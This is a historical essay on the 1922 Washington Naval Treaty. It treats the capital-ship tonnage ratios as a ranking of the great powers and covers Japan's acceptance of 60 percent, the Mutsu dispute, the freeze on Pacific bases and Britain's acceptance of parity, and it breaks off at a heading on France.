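# The Washington Naval Treaty's Tonnage Ratios as a Ranking of the Great Powers

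## What did the Washington treaty limit, and how was each power's share set?

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty, or Five-Power Treaty, on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's heaviest warships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty took effect in August 1923 and ended on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Tadashi Nakatani, 1914-1918-online, 2021) describes it as the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on the great powers' largest ships. Because the totals were unequal, they also amounted to a written ranking of the five states, and Japan disputed its place in that ranking throughout the treaty's later history.

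### The naval race of 1916 to 1921

In 1922 governments measured naval power in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried guns as heavy as a battleship's but gave up armour for speed. The judge John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate to the conference, told his government that "capital ship" was the newer name for a "ship of the line". Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, also lists the fleets that each power kept. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines were auxiliary ships, which scouted for and screened the battle fleet, and raided or protected trade.

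The First World War was a poor test of the battleship. The British and German battle fleets met in force only once, at Jutland in 1916, and neither destroyed the other, while German submarines did enormous damage to British merchant shipping. Yet the war set off bigger battleship programmes than any before it. The American programme of 1916 was for sixteen new capital ships. By November 1921 one was complete and the other fifteen were under construction, at a cost so far of more than $330 million. The Japanese parliament voted for eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Japan had finished one, the *Nagato*, had launched her sister, the *Mutsu*, and had begun building or gathering material for six more. Britain still had the largest fleet afloat, but much of it was ageing. Its only very large new ship was the battlecruiser *Hood*, of 41,200 tons, and it planned four more of about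 the same size.

The American and Japanese navies each regarded the other as the likeliest enemy, and Britain had to keep pace with both or lose its lead. None of the three governments could easily afford this. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes a deep post-war recession in the United States and a public that wanted military spending cut. For Britain, Nakatani argues, the worst outcome was a continued race in which the Royal Navy might finish third. According to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, likewise warned the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, by telegram that Britain would have to join a global arms race if the conference failed. The burden was probably heaviest on Japan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), a commentary from April of that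 year, put naval spending at nearly half of Japan's national revenues, against less than a tenth of federal revenue in the United States. These are one contemporary's figures and should be treated with some caution, but a modest error would not close the gap between them.

Domestic politics pushed the same way. Senator William Borah of Idaho tried to halt battleship building by cutting the navy's funding and introduced a resolution directing the president to call a conference. President Warren Harding resisted, then gave in as public support grew. The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the interwar treaties quotes Harding as planning to talk sweetly to the other powers at first and, if they refused, to tell them, "God damn you, it's a race!" The threat was credible because the United States was the richest of the three, but it involved some bluff, because the Congress that would have to fund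 a race was asking for disarmament.

### Why an unequal cap can express status

Status means a state's recognised standing relative to other states, so states cannot all raise their status at once. They could share most of the other gains they hoped for at Washington, since three governments that all stop building battleships can all save money and may all be safer.

Before 1922, the ranking of the navies below the British was partly a matter of opinion. Ships differed in age, guns, armour and speed, so a government could show its public whichever comparison flattered it. That became much harder once a treaty gave each state a single number in a common unit. The governments with smaller numbers also had to sign the treaty. Agreeing in writing to stay weaker than a rival for fifteen years is easier to resent than being weaker because of shipyards and budgets, which may change.

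Harding seems to have seen the danger that the ratios would be read as a ranking of the powers. "No pride need be humbled," he told the delegates when he opened the conference on 12 November 1921 (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). The French government saw this danger too, since when it ratified the treaty in 1923 it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests.

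Some objections to a low number concerned fighting strength rather than status. The ratio, meaning the fixed proportion between the permitted totals, affected who would win a battle. The Japanese navy based its case for a 70 percent share on a calculation of its chances in battle. Because the ratio for capital ships measured both fighting strength and rank, it is often hard to tell which of the two a government was defending.

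### Hughes's proposal

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, spoke after Harding and surprised the delegates by naming the ships he wanted destroyed. He first reminded them that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had declared limits on military spending desirable but had not set any. He concluded that governments could not regulate a shipbuilding race and had to end it, because each new programme gives a rival grounds for another.

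Under his plan, the United States, Britain and Japan would first abandon every capital ship under construction or planned and lay down no others for at least ten years, a pause that people soon called the naval holiday. The United States would give up its fifteen unfinished ships, which would have totalled 618,000 tons. Britain would drop its four new battlecruisers, totalling 172,000 tons. Japan would scrap seven ships, totalling about 289,000 tons, that it had started building or collected material for, and would cancel eight more that were only planned.

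The older ships to be scrapped were fifteen American, ten Japanese and nineteen British, some of which Britain had already scrapped. Together with the unfinished vessels, they totaled about 1.88 million tons. This would leave the United States with 18 capital ships, Britain with 22 and Japan with 10. The three powers could replace these ships as they wore out, but only up to a tonnage ceiling. The Spectator (1921) reported a week later that the ceiling was 500,000 tons each for the two larger navies. Japan's was 300,000.

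Hughes proposed the same five-to-three ratio for other warships. The United States and Britain would each be allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers to Japan's 270,000; 90,000 tons of submarines to Japan's 54,000; and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers to Japan's 48,000. He left the French and Italian shares for later because, he argued, the war had distorted the strength of their navies.

### What counts as existing strength

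Each power's share was based on what Hughes called existing naval strength. He argued that any other basis would reopen the competition, because every state can find reasons why it needs more ships. The rule sounds neutral and usefully gave the conference a starting point, but the shares depended on which ships counted as existing.

Hughes counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them, so a half-complete ship counted as half its size, according to an Australian Press Association dispatch of 19 November. That month he telegraphed his ambassador in Tokyo that this count gave a proportion nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6 (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). The Japanese delegation, by contrast, calculated the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan as 147, 100 and 70.5, Nakatani reports.

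The tonnages attached to Hughes's proposal are enough to show how two delegations could assess the same navies so differently. The first three rows below are calculated from those tonnages, with the American navy set at 100.

| What counts as existing | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships of every age | 100 | 139 | 63 |
| The same, with the *Mutsu* as a finished ship | 100 | 139 | 68 |
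| Finished ships plus all ships begun or cancelled under the plan with money or material committed, at full planned weight | 100 | 88 | 56 |
| The Japanese delegation's count | 100 | 147 | 70.5 |
| The American count, with part-built ships in proportion to completion | 100 | not given | nearer 50 than 60 |

Britain led by a wide margin in ships afloat, and Japan had about two-thirds of the American strength. The United States had by far the most tonnage under construction, so counting unfinished ships puts it ahead of Britain and reduces Japan to little more than half the American strength. Excluding the older ships that Hughes meant to scrap lowers Japan's figure further, to 53 in the third row.

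There was a reasonable case for the American rule of counting unfinished ships. The United States had spent a third of a billion dollars on ships it was offering to destroy, and counting only finished ships would have given it no credit for that spending. The rule also roughly showed where the naval race was heading. But a half-built battleship cannot fight, and under the plan these ships would never be finished. The United States was in effect claiming a larger permanent share based on ships it had promised to break up.

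Neither count produces the ratio that the conference adopted. Japan's 60 percent is higher than the American estimate and lower than the Japanese one. Britain and the United States were made equal, although one count put Britain clearly ahead and the other put the United States clearly ahead. In his telegram to Tokyo, Hughes wrote that his government had "not selected a ratio for Japan" but had taken strength as it stood. A few sentences later he wrote that it had suggested 10 to 6 in order "to be very liberal". The second account does not quite fit the first and is closer to the truth. Existing strength limited the ratios that anyone could plausibly argue for, and the American government picked a round number within those limits.

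### The dispute over the *Mutsu*

The delegates then had to redo the calculation because of one battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan listed her for scrapping because she had been launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned her. She was Japan's newest and most powerful ship, and the public, including schoolchildren, had donated money towards her.

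The original plan would have left each navy with one recently completed ship: Britain's *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and Japan's *Nagato*. Japan wanted to keep a second ship, whose quality concerned the other two powers more than her weight. The dispute deadlocked the talks on 30 November, according to the Navy General Board website. On 13 December Hughes, Balfour and the chief Japanese delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, met at length, and the United States then gave way on the ship, according to Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*.

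The official statement, which Press Association's *Smaller Navies* carried in full, set out what the others got in return. Hughes explained that tonnage would change little but fighting efficiency would change considerably, because Japan would now have two "post-Jutland" ships, built to designs that drew on the lessons of the 1916 battle. The United States would therefore complete two of the battleships it had offered to scrap, and would dispose of the older *North Dakota* and *Delaware*. Britain could build two new ships and would scrap four old ones when the new ones were ready. Japan gave up the older *Settsu* in exchange for the *Mutsu*. This gave the United States three post-Jutland ships, Britain three (including the *Hood*) and Japan two, about as near to 5:5:3 as such small numbers allow.

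With its two extra ships, the American fleet would come to about 525,000 tons, which exceeded the proposed limit of 500,000. The ceiling for the United States and Britain therefore rose to 525,000 tons each, and Japan's rose to three-fifths of that, or 315,000. Unlike the old totals, the new ones conveniently divided evenly by 35,000 tons, the maximum size of a new capital ship, giving exactly fifteen ships of that size at the higher ceiling and nine at the lower.

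Japan kept its ship, but its share did not increase. Hughes was willing to negotiate over tonnage, even letting two other navies build or finish four battleships between them during a building holiday, but he would not change the ratio. Salmond, whose own country's gift battlecruiser was on the list for destruction, thought the Japanese objection was justified and the deal was good for Britain, which would now get two modern ships that were not allowed under the first plan.

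### The limits in the treaty

The final treaty covered aircraft carriers as well as capital ships. The totals below are from the official British print, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), and the percentages are shares of the American figure.

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Share |
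|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |

Some later accounts confuse these totals with those Hughes first proposed. Somogyi and Blanton, for instance, give 500,000 and 300,000 tons as the treaty's limits. The French and Italian share is 1.67 on a scale where the United States has 5, but it often appears as 1.75, which is correct only for the abandoned ceiling of 500,000 tons.

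Japan's share is the same in both columns, but France and Italy got noticeably larger shares in carriers, probably because of the size of the ships. An ordinary carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, so the carrier totals gave the United States and Britain five full-sized ships each and Japan three. A third of the American total would have been 45,000 tons, too little for two. With 60,000 tons, France and Italy could each have two, with some tonnage to spare. Carriers were still experimental in 1922 and few people ranked navies by them, which must have made it easier to grant the larger shares.

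The treaty gave the five powers unequal tonnage totals but applied the same limits to their individual ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. Carriers were limited to 27,000 tons and 8-inch guns, though each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons, and new ones could not carry guns above 8 inches. Battleships had been growing for years, and the 35,000-ton rule ended plans for ships well above that size. These limits did not rank the powers, since an Italian battleship could be as large as an American one. If Italy had been able to pay for fifteen of them, only its fleet total would have prevented it from building them.

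The conference did not adopt Hughes's wider scheme, which set a ratio for every class of ship. Britain wanted to abolish submarines. When that failed, its delegates refused any limit on the cruisers and destroyers that hunted them. Salmond's report explains that during the war Germany had on average no more than nine or ten submarines operating near the British coast at a time, and Britain had needed an average of at least three thousand vessels to counter them. The treaty therefore did not limit the number or total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It also froze most fortifications and naval bases in the western Pacific, which mattered a good deal to Japan.

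In 1921 navies weighed ships in different ways, so their tonnage totals were not directly comparable. For example, the official statement on the *Mutsu* settlement limited each of the two new British ships to 35,000 tons by British standards of measurement, which came to 37,000 by American ones. The negotiators settled on standard displacement, which was the weight of the complete ship with crew, ammunition, stores and provisions, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, so a navy that had to cross oceans could carry plenty of fuel without using up its allowance. The rule applied only to future ships, while existing ones kept the weights their own governments had assigned.

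### Why the fleets did not match the ratio

The treaty's tonnage totals capped the fleets that the powers would have once new ships had replaced old ones. Until then, the treaty named the ships that each navy could keep, and the total tonnages of those ships were not in a 5:5:3 ratio.

| Power | Ships kept at first | Tons kept at first | Tons after the ships agreed in the *Mutsu* settlement | Share of American tonnage | Share under the ceilings |
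|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,850 | 100% | 100% |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 558,950 | 106% | 100% |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 301,320 | 57% | 60% |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | about 217,700 | 41% | 33% |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | about 179,900 | 34% | 33% |

The French and Italian figures are converted from the metric tons in the treaty's lists. Each navy had calculated the tonnage of its existing ships differently, so a difference of a few points in the last two columns does not mean much. The difference is clearer for France, whose fleet was more than 40,000 tons above its ceiling according to the treaty's lists. Salmond wrote that France and Italy had no ships to destroy because their fleets did not exceed the prescribed ratio, but France kept its ships because the ceiling did not yet apply.

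An American officer complained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* of January 1923 that Britain would have twenty ships to America's eighteen, and a tonnage advantage equal to almost one capital ship. The official statement of December 1921 had already justified the extra tonnage as compensation for the greater age of the British ships. In allowing it, the negotiators departed from the principle that tonnage measures strength, as they had over the *Mutsu*, because an old battleship was worth less per ton than a new one.

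The gap was to close slowly. A capital ship had to be twenty years old before a new one could replace it, with exceptions that the treaty listed year by year. Apart from the two new British ships, Britain, the United States and Japan could not lay down any capital ships until 1931; France and Italy could start in 1927. Each time a new ship entered service, the navy had to scrap older ones. If Britain, the United States and Japan followed the timetable, Britain and the United States would have fifteen capital ships each in 1942, and Japan would have nine, but the treaty was guaranteed to remain in force only until the end of 1936.

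## Why did Japan accept 60 percent when its navy had asked for 70?

The treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of capital ships, 60 percent of the American ceiling. Its navy had asked for 70 percent, or 367,500 tons. The difference was equal to one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size, and many Japanese officers believed it could decide a war with the United States. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, did not dispute their military reasoning, but he thought Japan could not afford a building race against the Americans. In return for accepting 60 percent, he obtained a freeze on American bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet more effective.

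### The arithmetic of 70 percent

The navy's demand for 70 percent went back to 1907, when the highest council of the Japanese state approved an Imperial National Defence Policy. By then, as the historian Sadao Asada shows in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), a collection edited by Goldstein and Maurer, the navy had settled on three linked guidelines. It needed 70 percent of American strength, it should build eight battleships and eight battlecruisers to reach that ratio, and it should plan against the United States as its "hypothetical enemy".

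At first, Japan's naval planners chose the United States as their hypothetical enemy mainly to justify large budgets. They measured their needs against the strongest fleet that could confront Japan, friendly or not, and the American navy was large. During the First World War, however, Japan expanded in China and Siberia, the United States tried to contain it, and agitation against Japanese immigrants revived in California. By 1918 a growing number of officers expected war with the United States.

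In that war the Japanese fleet was to capture the American naval base on Luzon, in the Philippines, intercept the main American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and destroy it in one great battle, much as Japan had done to a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. The planners assumed an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. The table applies their rule to an American fleet at the treaty ceiling of 525,000 tons. The last row uses the ships the two navies actually kept initially.

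| Japan's share of American tonnage | Japanese tons | American strength as a multiple of Japanese | Part of the American fleet needed for a 50 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 367,500 | 1.43 | 105% |
| 66.7% | 350,000 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 60% | 315,000 | 1.67 | 90% |
| 57% (ships kept at first) | 301,320 | 1.75 | 86% |

The Americans were supposed to need a 50 percent advantage over Japan, which they would have if Japan's tonnage was no more than two-thirds of theirs. A 70 percent ratio would have kept them just short of that advantage, while 60 percent gave them more than they needed. In ships of 35,000 tons, two-thirds meant ten Japanese battleships against fifteen American ones, and the treaty limited Japan to nine.

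Japanese officers had reason to think that the Americans used the same rule. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan. From this and similar reports, the Naval General Staff gathered that the American navy wanted a superiority of at least three to two before it would advance into the western Pacific and cut off Japan's trade. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, reasoned that the Americans insisted on 60 percent and the Japanese on 70 because both navies had started from the same data and reached the same conclusion. If he was right, no ratio could have satisfied both, because a Japanese fleet large enough to be safe from the American advance would also have been large enough to stop the Americans from relieving the Philippines.

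The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the whole American fleet would reach a battle thousands of miles from home. If more than a tenth of the American capital ships were in dockyards, guarding the Atlantic or damaged on the voyage, Japan would have met its planners' standard with 60 percent. The planners' rule also did not account for submarines, aircraft or differences in the age of the ships. If Britain had joined the Americans, the two fleets together would have outweighed Japan's by more than three to one at 60 percent and by nearly three to one at 70, so the disputed ten percentage points would have made little difference.

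The calculation also assumed an early battle. Asada notes that some Japanese officers later wondered what would happen if the Americans kept their main fleet at home until they had built up overwhelming strength. No peacetime ratio would have protected Japan against that strategy.

### The two Katōs

The minister and the vice admiral shared a surname but were not related. Both believed that the First World War had shown how much depended on industry and that the United States had far more of it than Japan, but they drew opposite conclusions.

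Katō Kanji argued that the Americans could turn their wealth into warships once a war began, so they needed only a modest fleet in peacetime. Japan could not, so it needed a large fleet from the start and had to win quickly, before the war became a contest of economies. Katō Tomosaburō believed that no fleet would be adequate without industrial and commercial strength behind it, and that Japan should keep "a peacetime armament commensurate with its national strength". A large fleet that weakened the economy would leave Japan less able to fight the long war that both men feared.

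Katō Kanji also argued that Japan, as a sovereign nation, had a right to parity, meaning a permitted total equal to the American and British ones. On this view, 70 percent was already a concession, and 60 percent was an "unequal treaty" dictated by the other two powers. But The Spectator reported that the minister, when he accepted Hughes's proposal in principle, said Japan had never claimed a navy equal to that of Britain or America. He also cabled Tokyo that the idea of Anglo-American coercion was "a fantasy".

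In July 1921 a special navy committee resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 percent or more. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō anticipated a dispute and ignored the resolution to leave himself room to negotiate. Prime Minister Hara Kei had chosen Katō to lead the delegation because Hara believed that no civilian could restrain the navy. An admiral on active duty therefore had to exercise civilian control over his own service. Katō recognized that this was odd, and during the conference he began to consider having civilians serve as navy minister.

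According to Asada, Hughes's opening speech left Katō "dumbfounded", but he decided at once that Japan had no choice but to accept. He did not tell the Americans this. Within days the newspapers carried what looked like an official statement from him that Japan should have a proportion "slightly greater than 60 percent". Hughes quoted it to his ambassador in Tokyo in a telegram that the U.S. State Department has published. In early December Katō was still telling Hughes and Balfour that he believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent, probably because he was holding out for something in return.

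Katō Kanji went behind the minister's back and ordered the delegation's telegraph officer to send his dissenting views straight to the Naval General Staff, in a text drafted by his confidant, Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa. But the minister had already used his own channel to the vice-minister in Tokyo to win the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the victor of Tsushima and the most influential man in the navy. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, someone saw Katō Kanji in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." His followers later led the navy's revolt against the treaties.

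The minister thought it more important to improve Japan's international position and its relations with the United States and Britain than to secure 70 percent, because the surest defence against America was not to fight it. He never claimed that 60 percent was enough to win the planned battle. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) quotes his admission that Katō Kanji's position was "quite proper if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense". The two men were addressing different questions, so better calculations of naval strength would not have settled their disagreement.

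### What Japan could afford

Katō Tomosaburō had designed the plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and he was the first to see that Japan would never complete it. In February 1919 he told a parliamentary budget subcommittee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States.

The economy then worsened when a panic in the spring of 1920 ended Japan's wartime boom. The government kept increasing its spending for two more years with borrowed money, according to *ワシントン軍縮体制および関東大震災の財務処理*, a chapter of the Ministry of Finance's official history. Takahashi Korekiyo's cabinet, which took office in November 1921, cut the 1922 budget by 110 million yen. In March 1922, a few weeks after the treaty was signed, the lower house unanimously passed a motion asking the army to save 40 million yen as well. At the start of the conference, the delegates had also spoken of escaping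 "the burden of defense that stifles our industry", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

Japan's need for foreign loans gave it another reason to settle. Oh argues that the country needed them to continue industrialising, and quotes the minister's view that munitions were useless to a country that could not exploit industrial power and encourage trade. After the world war the United States had more capital to lend than any other country, so an arms race with the Americans would have set Japan against its most promising lender. However, the evidence that Japan needed foreign loans in general is stronger than the evidence that American loans in particular decided the matter.

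By most economic measures, 60 percent was a generous share. If every unfinished ship had been completed, Japan would have had about 56 percent of the American tonnage, and its unfinished ships came to 47 percent of the American tonnage under construction. The gap in national output was much wider, with Japan's economy probably less than a fifth the size of the American one. Japan was already spending a far larger part of its revenue on its navy than the United States was, so it could do little to respond if the Americans spent more.

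Historians disagree about what would have happened without a treaty. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, argues that Japan, the weakest of the three great naval powers, would have fallen far behind if the race had continued, and that in naval terms it did better at Washington than either of the others. Thomas Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, thinks that Hughes probably got the United States a better ratio by not building than he would have by building, because the American public did not want to pay for a larger navy.

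Without a treaty, Japan's relative strength would have depended largely on Congress. The United States had the money and the shipyards to leave Japan far behind, but Congress was already looking for ways to stop building, and it spent little on new ships in the following years. If that mood had lasted without a treaty, Japan might have ended up well above 60 percent. Katō could not have known in 1921 that it would last, and a Japanese refusal was the event most likely to persuade Congress to finish the ships under construction. He was sensible not to take the risk, even if Buckley is right about how the race would have turned out.

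### The freeze on Pacific bases

Katō cared more about American bases in the Philippines and Guam than about a few points of the ratio, and on 1 December he suggested to Balfour that the powers stop fortifying the Pacific. The next day he put the idea to Hughes. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records parts of the minutes of that meeting, which an American diplomat read out at the State Department in 1936. Katō said he did not want to argue about technical matters. His difficulty was justifying 60 percent to his own people, who also expected him to save the battleship *Mutsu*. News of fortifications on American islands always caused alarm in Japan, he said, so it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen Guam, the Philippines or Hawaii. Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and Ōshima as they were, though even then he would find 60 percent hard to accept.

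Hughes at first doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own possessions. His own idea was to let either country build fortifications after giving notice, and let the other then cancel the whole naval agreement. By the second day he was willing to consider a freeze if it applied to everyone and Japan accepted the rest of the settlement. The rest included his naval plan and the Four-Power Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's islands in the Pacific.

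The result was Article XIX of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), available in "The World and Japan" Database. It bound the United States, Britain and Japan to keep fortifications and naval bases in listed territories as they were when the treaty was signed. They could not build new ones, enlarge repair facilities or add to coast defences, though they could replace worn-out weapons.

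- For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians. Hawaii was exempt, although Katō had asked for its inclusion.
- For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the British islands in the Pacific east of 110 degrees east, except those belonging to Australia and New Zealand or lying close to Canada. Singapore is west of that line, so Britain could build a base there.
- For Japan, it covered the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Ōshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores, a longer list than Katō had offered. The main Japanese islands were exempt.

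Japan also governed the Marshall and Caroline Islands, which lie near the route from Hawaii to Guam, under a League of Nations mandate. The mandate separately forbade military and naval bases there, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1937).

The freeze mattered so much because of distance. According to the American naval commentary of April 1922 published by Teaching American History, Guam was 3,300 miles from Hawaii and Manila another 1,500 miles beyond it, while both were within 1,400 miles of the great bases in Japan. A fleet could steam from Hawaii to Guam but had to refuel before reaching the Philippines, so a defended base at Guam would let the Americans fight in Japanese waters. The commentator thought that without such a base, Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines in about two weeks. The American fleet, however large, would then be powerless beyond about 2,000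 miles west of Hawaii and would need about three years to win back a base.

By the planners' rule, the American fleet had to bring nine-tenths of its strength to the battle. That would have been very difficult after a voyage of nearly 5,000 miles with no dockyard at the far end. The freeze may well have been worth more to Japan than the ten percentage points it gave up, at least in the first months of a war. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the freeze improved Japan's odds of winning the expected battle. It also made it harder for either country to attack the other.

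The American commentator went further and called the argument over 60 or 70 percent "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. This is only partly convincing. Katō Tomosaburō did think the bases mattered more, and rumours that the Japanese were raising the subject began in the first week of the conference. But Katō Kanji and the Naval General Staff wanted 70 percent for its own sake and remained furious after Japan obtained the freeze.

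The United States also may not have given up much. At the 1936 meeting Admiral William Standley said that his country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and General Stanley Embick said that the army considered them indefensible. Congress might never have paid for a large base at Guam. Japan gained a guarantee that the Americans could not change their minds while the treaty lasted. But this protection was tied to the ratio, and both lapsed when the treaty ended.

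### The decoded telegrams

Katō did not know that Hughes had access to decoded Japanese telegrams during the talks. The State Department and the army jointly funded a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, later famous as the American Black Chamber. By the U.S. Army's count, it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Ferris writes that these included secret telegrams setting out the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. Hughes could therefore refuse 70 percent with much less fear that the Japanese would go home.

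*Yardley and Yap*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, presents this as the United States out-negotiating Japan. Ferris accepts that the telegrams helped the Americans push Japan down to its minimum, but he thinks the same ratio might have emerged anyway. The United States and Britain both insisted on it and had strong bargaining positions, and *The New York Times* guessed, without reading any telegrams, how far Japan would go.

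A newspaper report of 2 December, held in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, described a split in the Japanese delegation. According to the report, the naval men would hold out for 70 percent as long as they could, while the civilians were ready to accept Hughes's plan and hoped for something in return. This fairly described the next fortnight, although the leading advocate of compromise was himself an admiral.

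The telegrams probably affected how firmly Hughes held to 60 percent more than they affected the outcome. A negotiator less sure of Tokyo's position might have offered 65 percent to save the conference, which would still have left Japan just short of the two-thirds its planners needed. Even knowing the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept, Hughes had to give way on the *Mutsu* and on the Pacific bases to get it.

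### A place among the three leading navies

Japan's leaders also wanted the Western powers to treat their country as an equal, and had recently been publicly rebuffed. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan proposed a racial equality clause for the covenant of the League of Nations. Japan first offered it as an amendment to an article on religious freedom, which the commission drafting the covenant rejected in February. On 11 April a majority supported a version for the preamble, but President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that the decision had to be unanimous.

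*The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* (Shimazu, 1995) argues that Japan originally wanted to secure its own position as a great power among Western ones, not the equality of all races. Japan also wanted to resolve the dispute over Japanese immigration and to help Hara defend membership of the League against sceptics at home. Britain opposed the racial equality clause largely because its Dominions, above all Australia, took it as a demand for free immigration. The Japanese delegate Makino Nobuaki warned the other powers that pride was "one of the most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action".

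Japan did not raise the subject again at Washington. According to a September 1921 cable from Tokyo, also in Papers Past, this was because the Americans had indicated they would approve an agreement on immigration. The invitation to the conference had caused anxiety, and part of the Japanese press called it the greatest calamity in the empire's history. But refusing to attend would have isolated Japan, and the delegates hoped that a successful conference would "wipe out the stigma of a militaristic and aggressive nation".

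The naval treaty gave Japan's leaders some of the recognition that the League had not. It allowed Japan 1.8 times the capital-ship tonnage of France or Italy, which ranked the only non-white great power third in the world in a document that four Western governments had signed. Oh argues that the bargain was mainly an exchange in which Japan's leaders gave up military strength to gain standing. This fits what the minister said about Japan's international position, but Japan also had financial reasons to accept, and it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

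The way the Americans negotiated also mattered. The delegates reported to Tokyo that the Americans were surprisingly friendly compared with their attitude in Paris, that they had made "efforts not to hurt our feelings or honor", and that Hughes had respected Japan's position as far as he could. The delegates had an interest in saying so, since they were recommending a settlement they had helped to make. Katō was still praising the Americans after he came home. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan and the World* (1922), he told the cabinet in March 1922 that their naval proposal would go down in history as the most statesmanlike stroke any nation had made.

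He had been less confident about the Japanese public. At the meeting of 2 December he had warned Hughes and Balfour that unless he could fully satisfy his countrymen, the concession on the ratio and the *Mutsu* would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people".

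## How did the other powers take their places in the ranking?

Katō's warning raises the question of whether a low number is enough to cause resentment, and the other powers' reactions suggest it is not. France, Italy and later Germany each agreed to about a third of British tonnage, a much smaller share than Japan's, yet Italy and Germany were pleased. France was offended, largely because it was ranked level with Italy. Britain gave up its old claim to the world's strongest navy with fairly little protest.

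### Britain accepts an equal

Before the war, British governments had tried to keep a navy as strong as the next two combined. In 1920 and 1921 Britain dropped this two-power standard and aimed only to match the largest foreign navy. According to B. J. C. McKercher, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, the Admiralty admitted in 1920 that this was "the utmost we can hope for", but the government did not say so publicly. When Hughes proposed equal fleets the following year, he was asking Britain to commit by treaty to a standard it had already accepted.

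Lack of money was the main reason Britain could not continue its naval race with the United States. Britain had borrowed heavily from the Americans during the war, and its unemployment was high. Schake (2017), in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, writes that the British thought parity demeaning because their empire needed a fleet in three oceans, but they could not persuade the Harding administration that they needed more ships than the Americans.

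Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, argues that historians have put too much weight on finance and that the Cabinet had also lost faith in the battleship. Arguments over Jutland and the submarine led ministers to order an inquiry, independent of the Admiralty, into whether the capital ship had a future. Ministers who doubted the value of battleships had less reason to fight for the largest number of them. The two explanations are compatible, since a government short of money has good reason to listen to doubts about its most expensive weapon.

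The British admirals objected to other parts of Hughes's plan much more than to parity. The day after his speech, the Admiralty's team in Washington accepted the 5:5:3 ratio, asking only that the powers reconsider it if Germany or Russia rebuilt a fleet. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the navy, attacked the ten-year building holiday. Britain had already gone five years without laying down new battleships, he wrote, and this had almost ruined the armament firms. Ten more years would require a large subsidy to keep the firms in business, followed by a rush to replace the whole fleet at once. His staff preferred keeping two docks busy all the time to using six docks for seven years in every twenty. They also wanted no limit on cruisers for protecting trade. Balfour raised both replacement and cruisers when he welcomed the plan on 15 November.

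Later critics were harsher. Global Maritime History summarises the historian Corelli Barnett's view that "hapless" diplomats threw away British superiority over the objections of senior officers. It contrasts this with Ferris's argument that foreign building would have weakened Britain's naval position at the same rate without a treaty. The Admiralty's private admission in 1920 supports Ferris's argument.

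British tolerance of parity had limits. When the Americans asked for parity in cruisers at Geneva in 1927, Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, warned the Cabinet against American superiority "speciously disguised as parity". The government announced that it did not mind the United States building as many cruisers as Britain, but it would not sign a treaty to that effect because Britain might need more ships in an emergency. The British seem to have minded a binding limit on the ships that protected their food supply more than equality with the United States. A Labour government conceded parity in cruisers in 1930.

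### France's opening demand and Hughes's appeal

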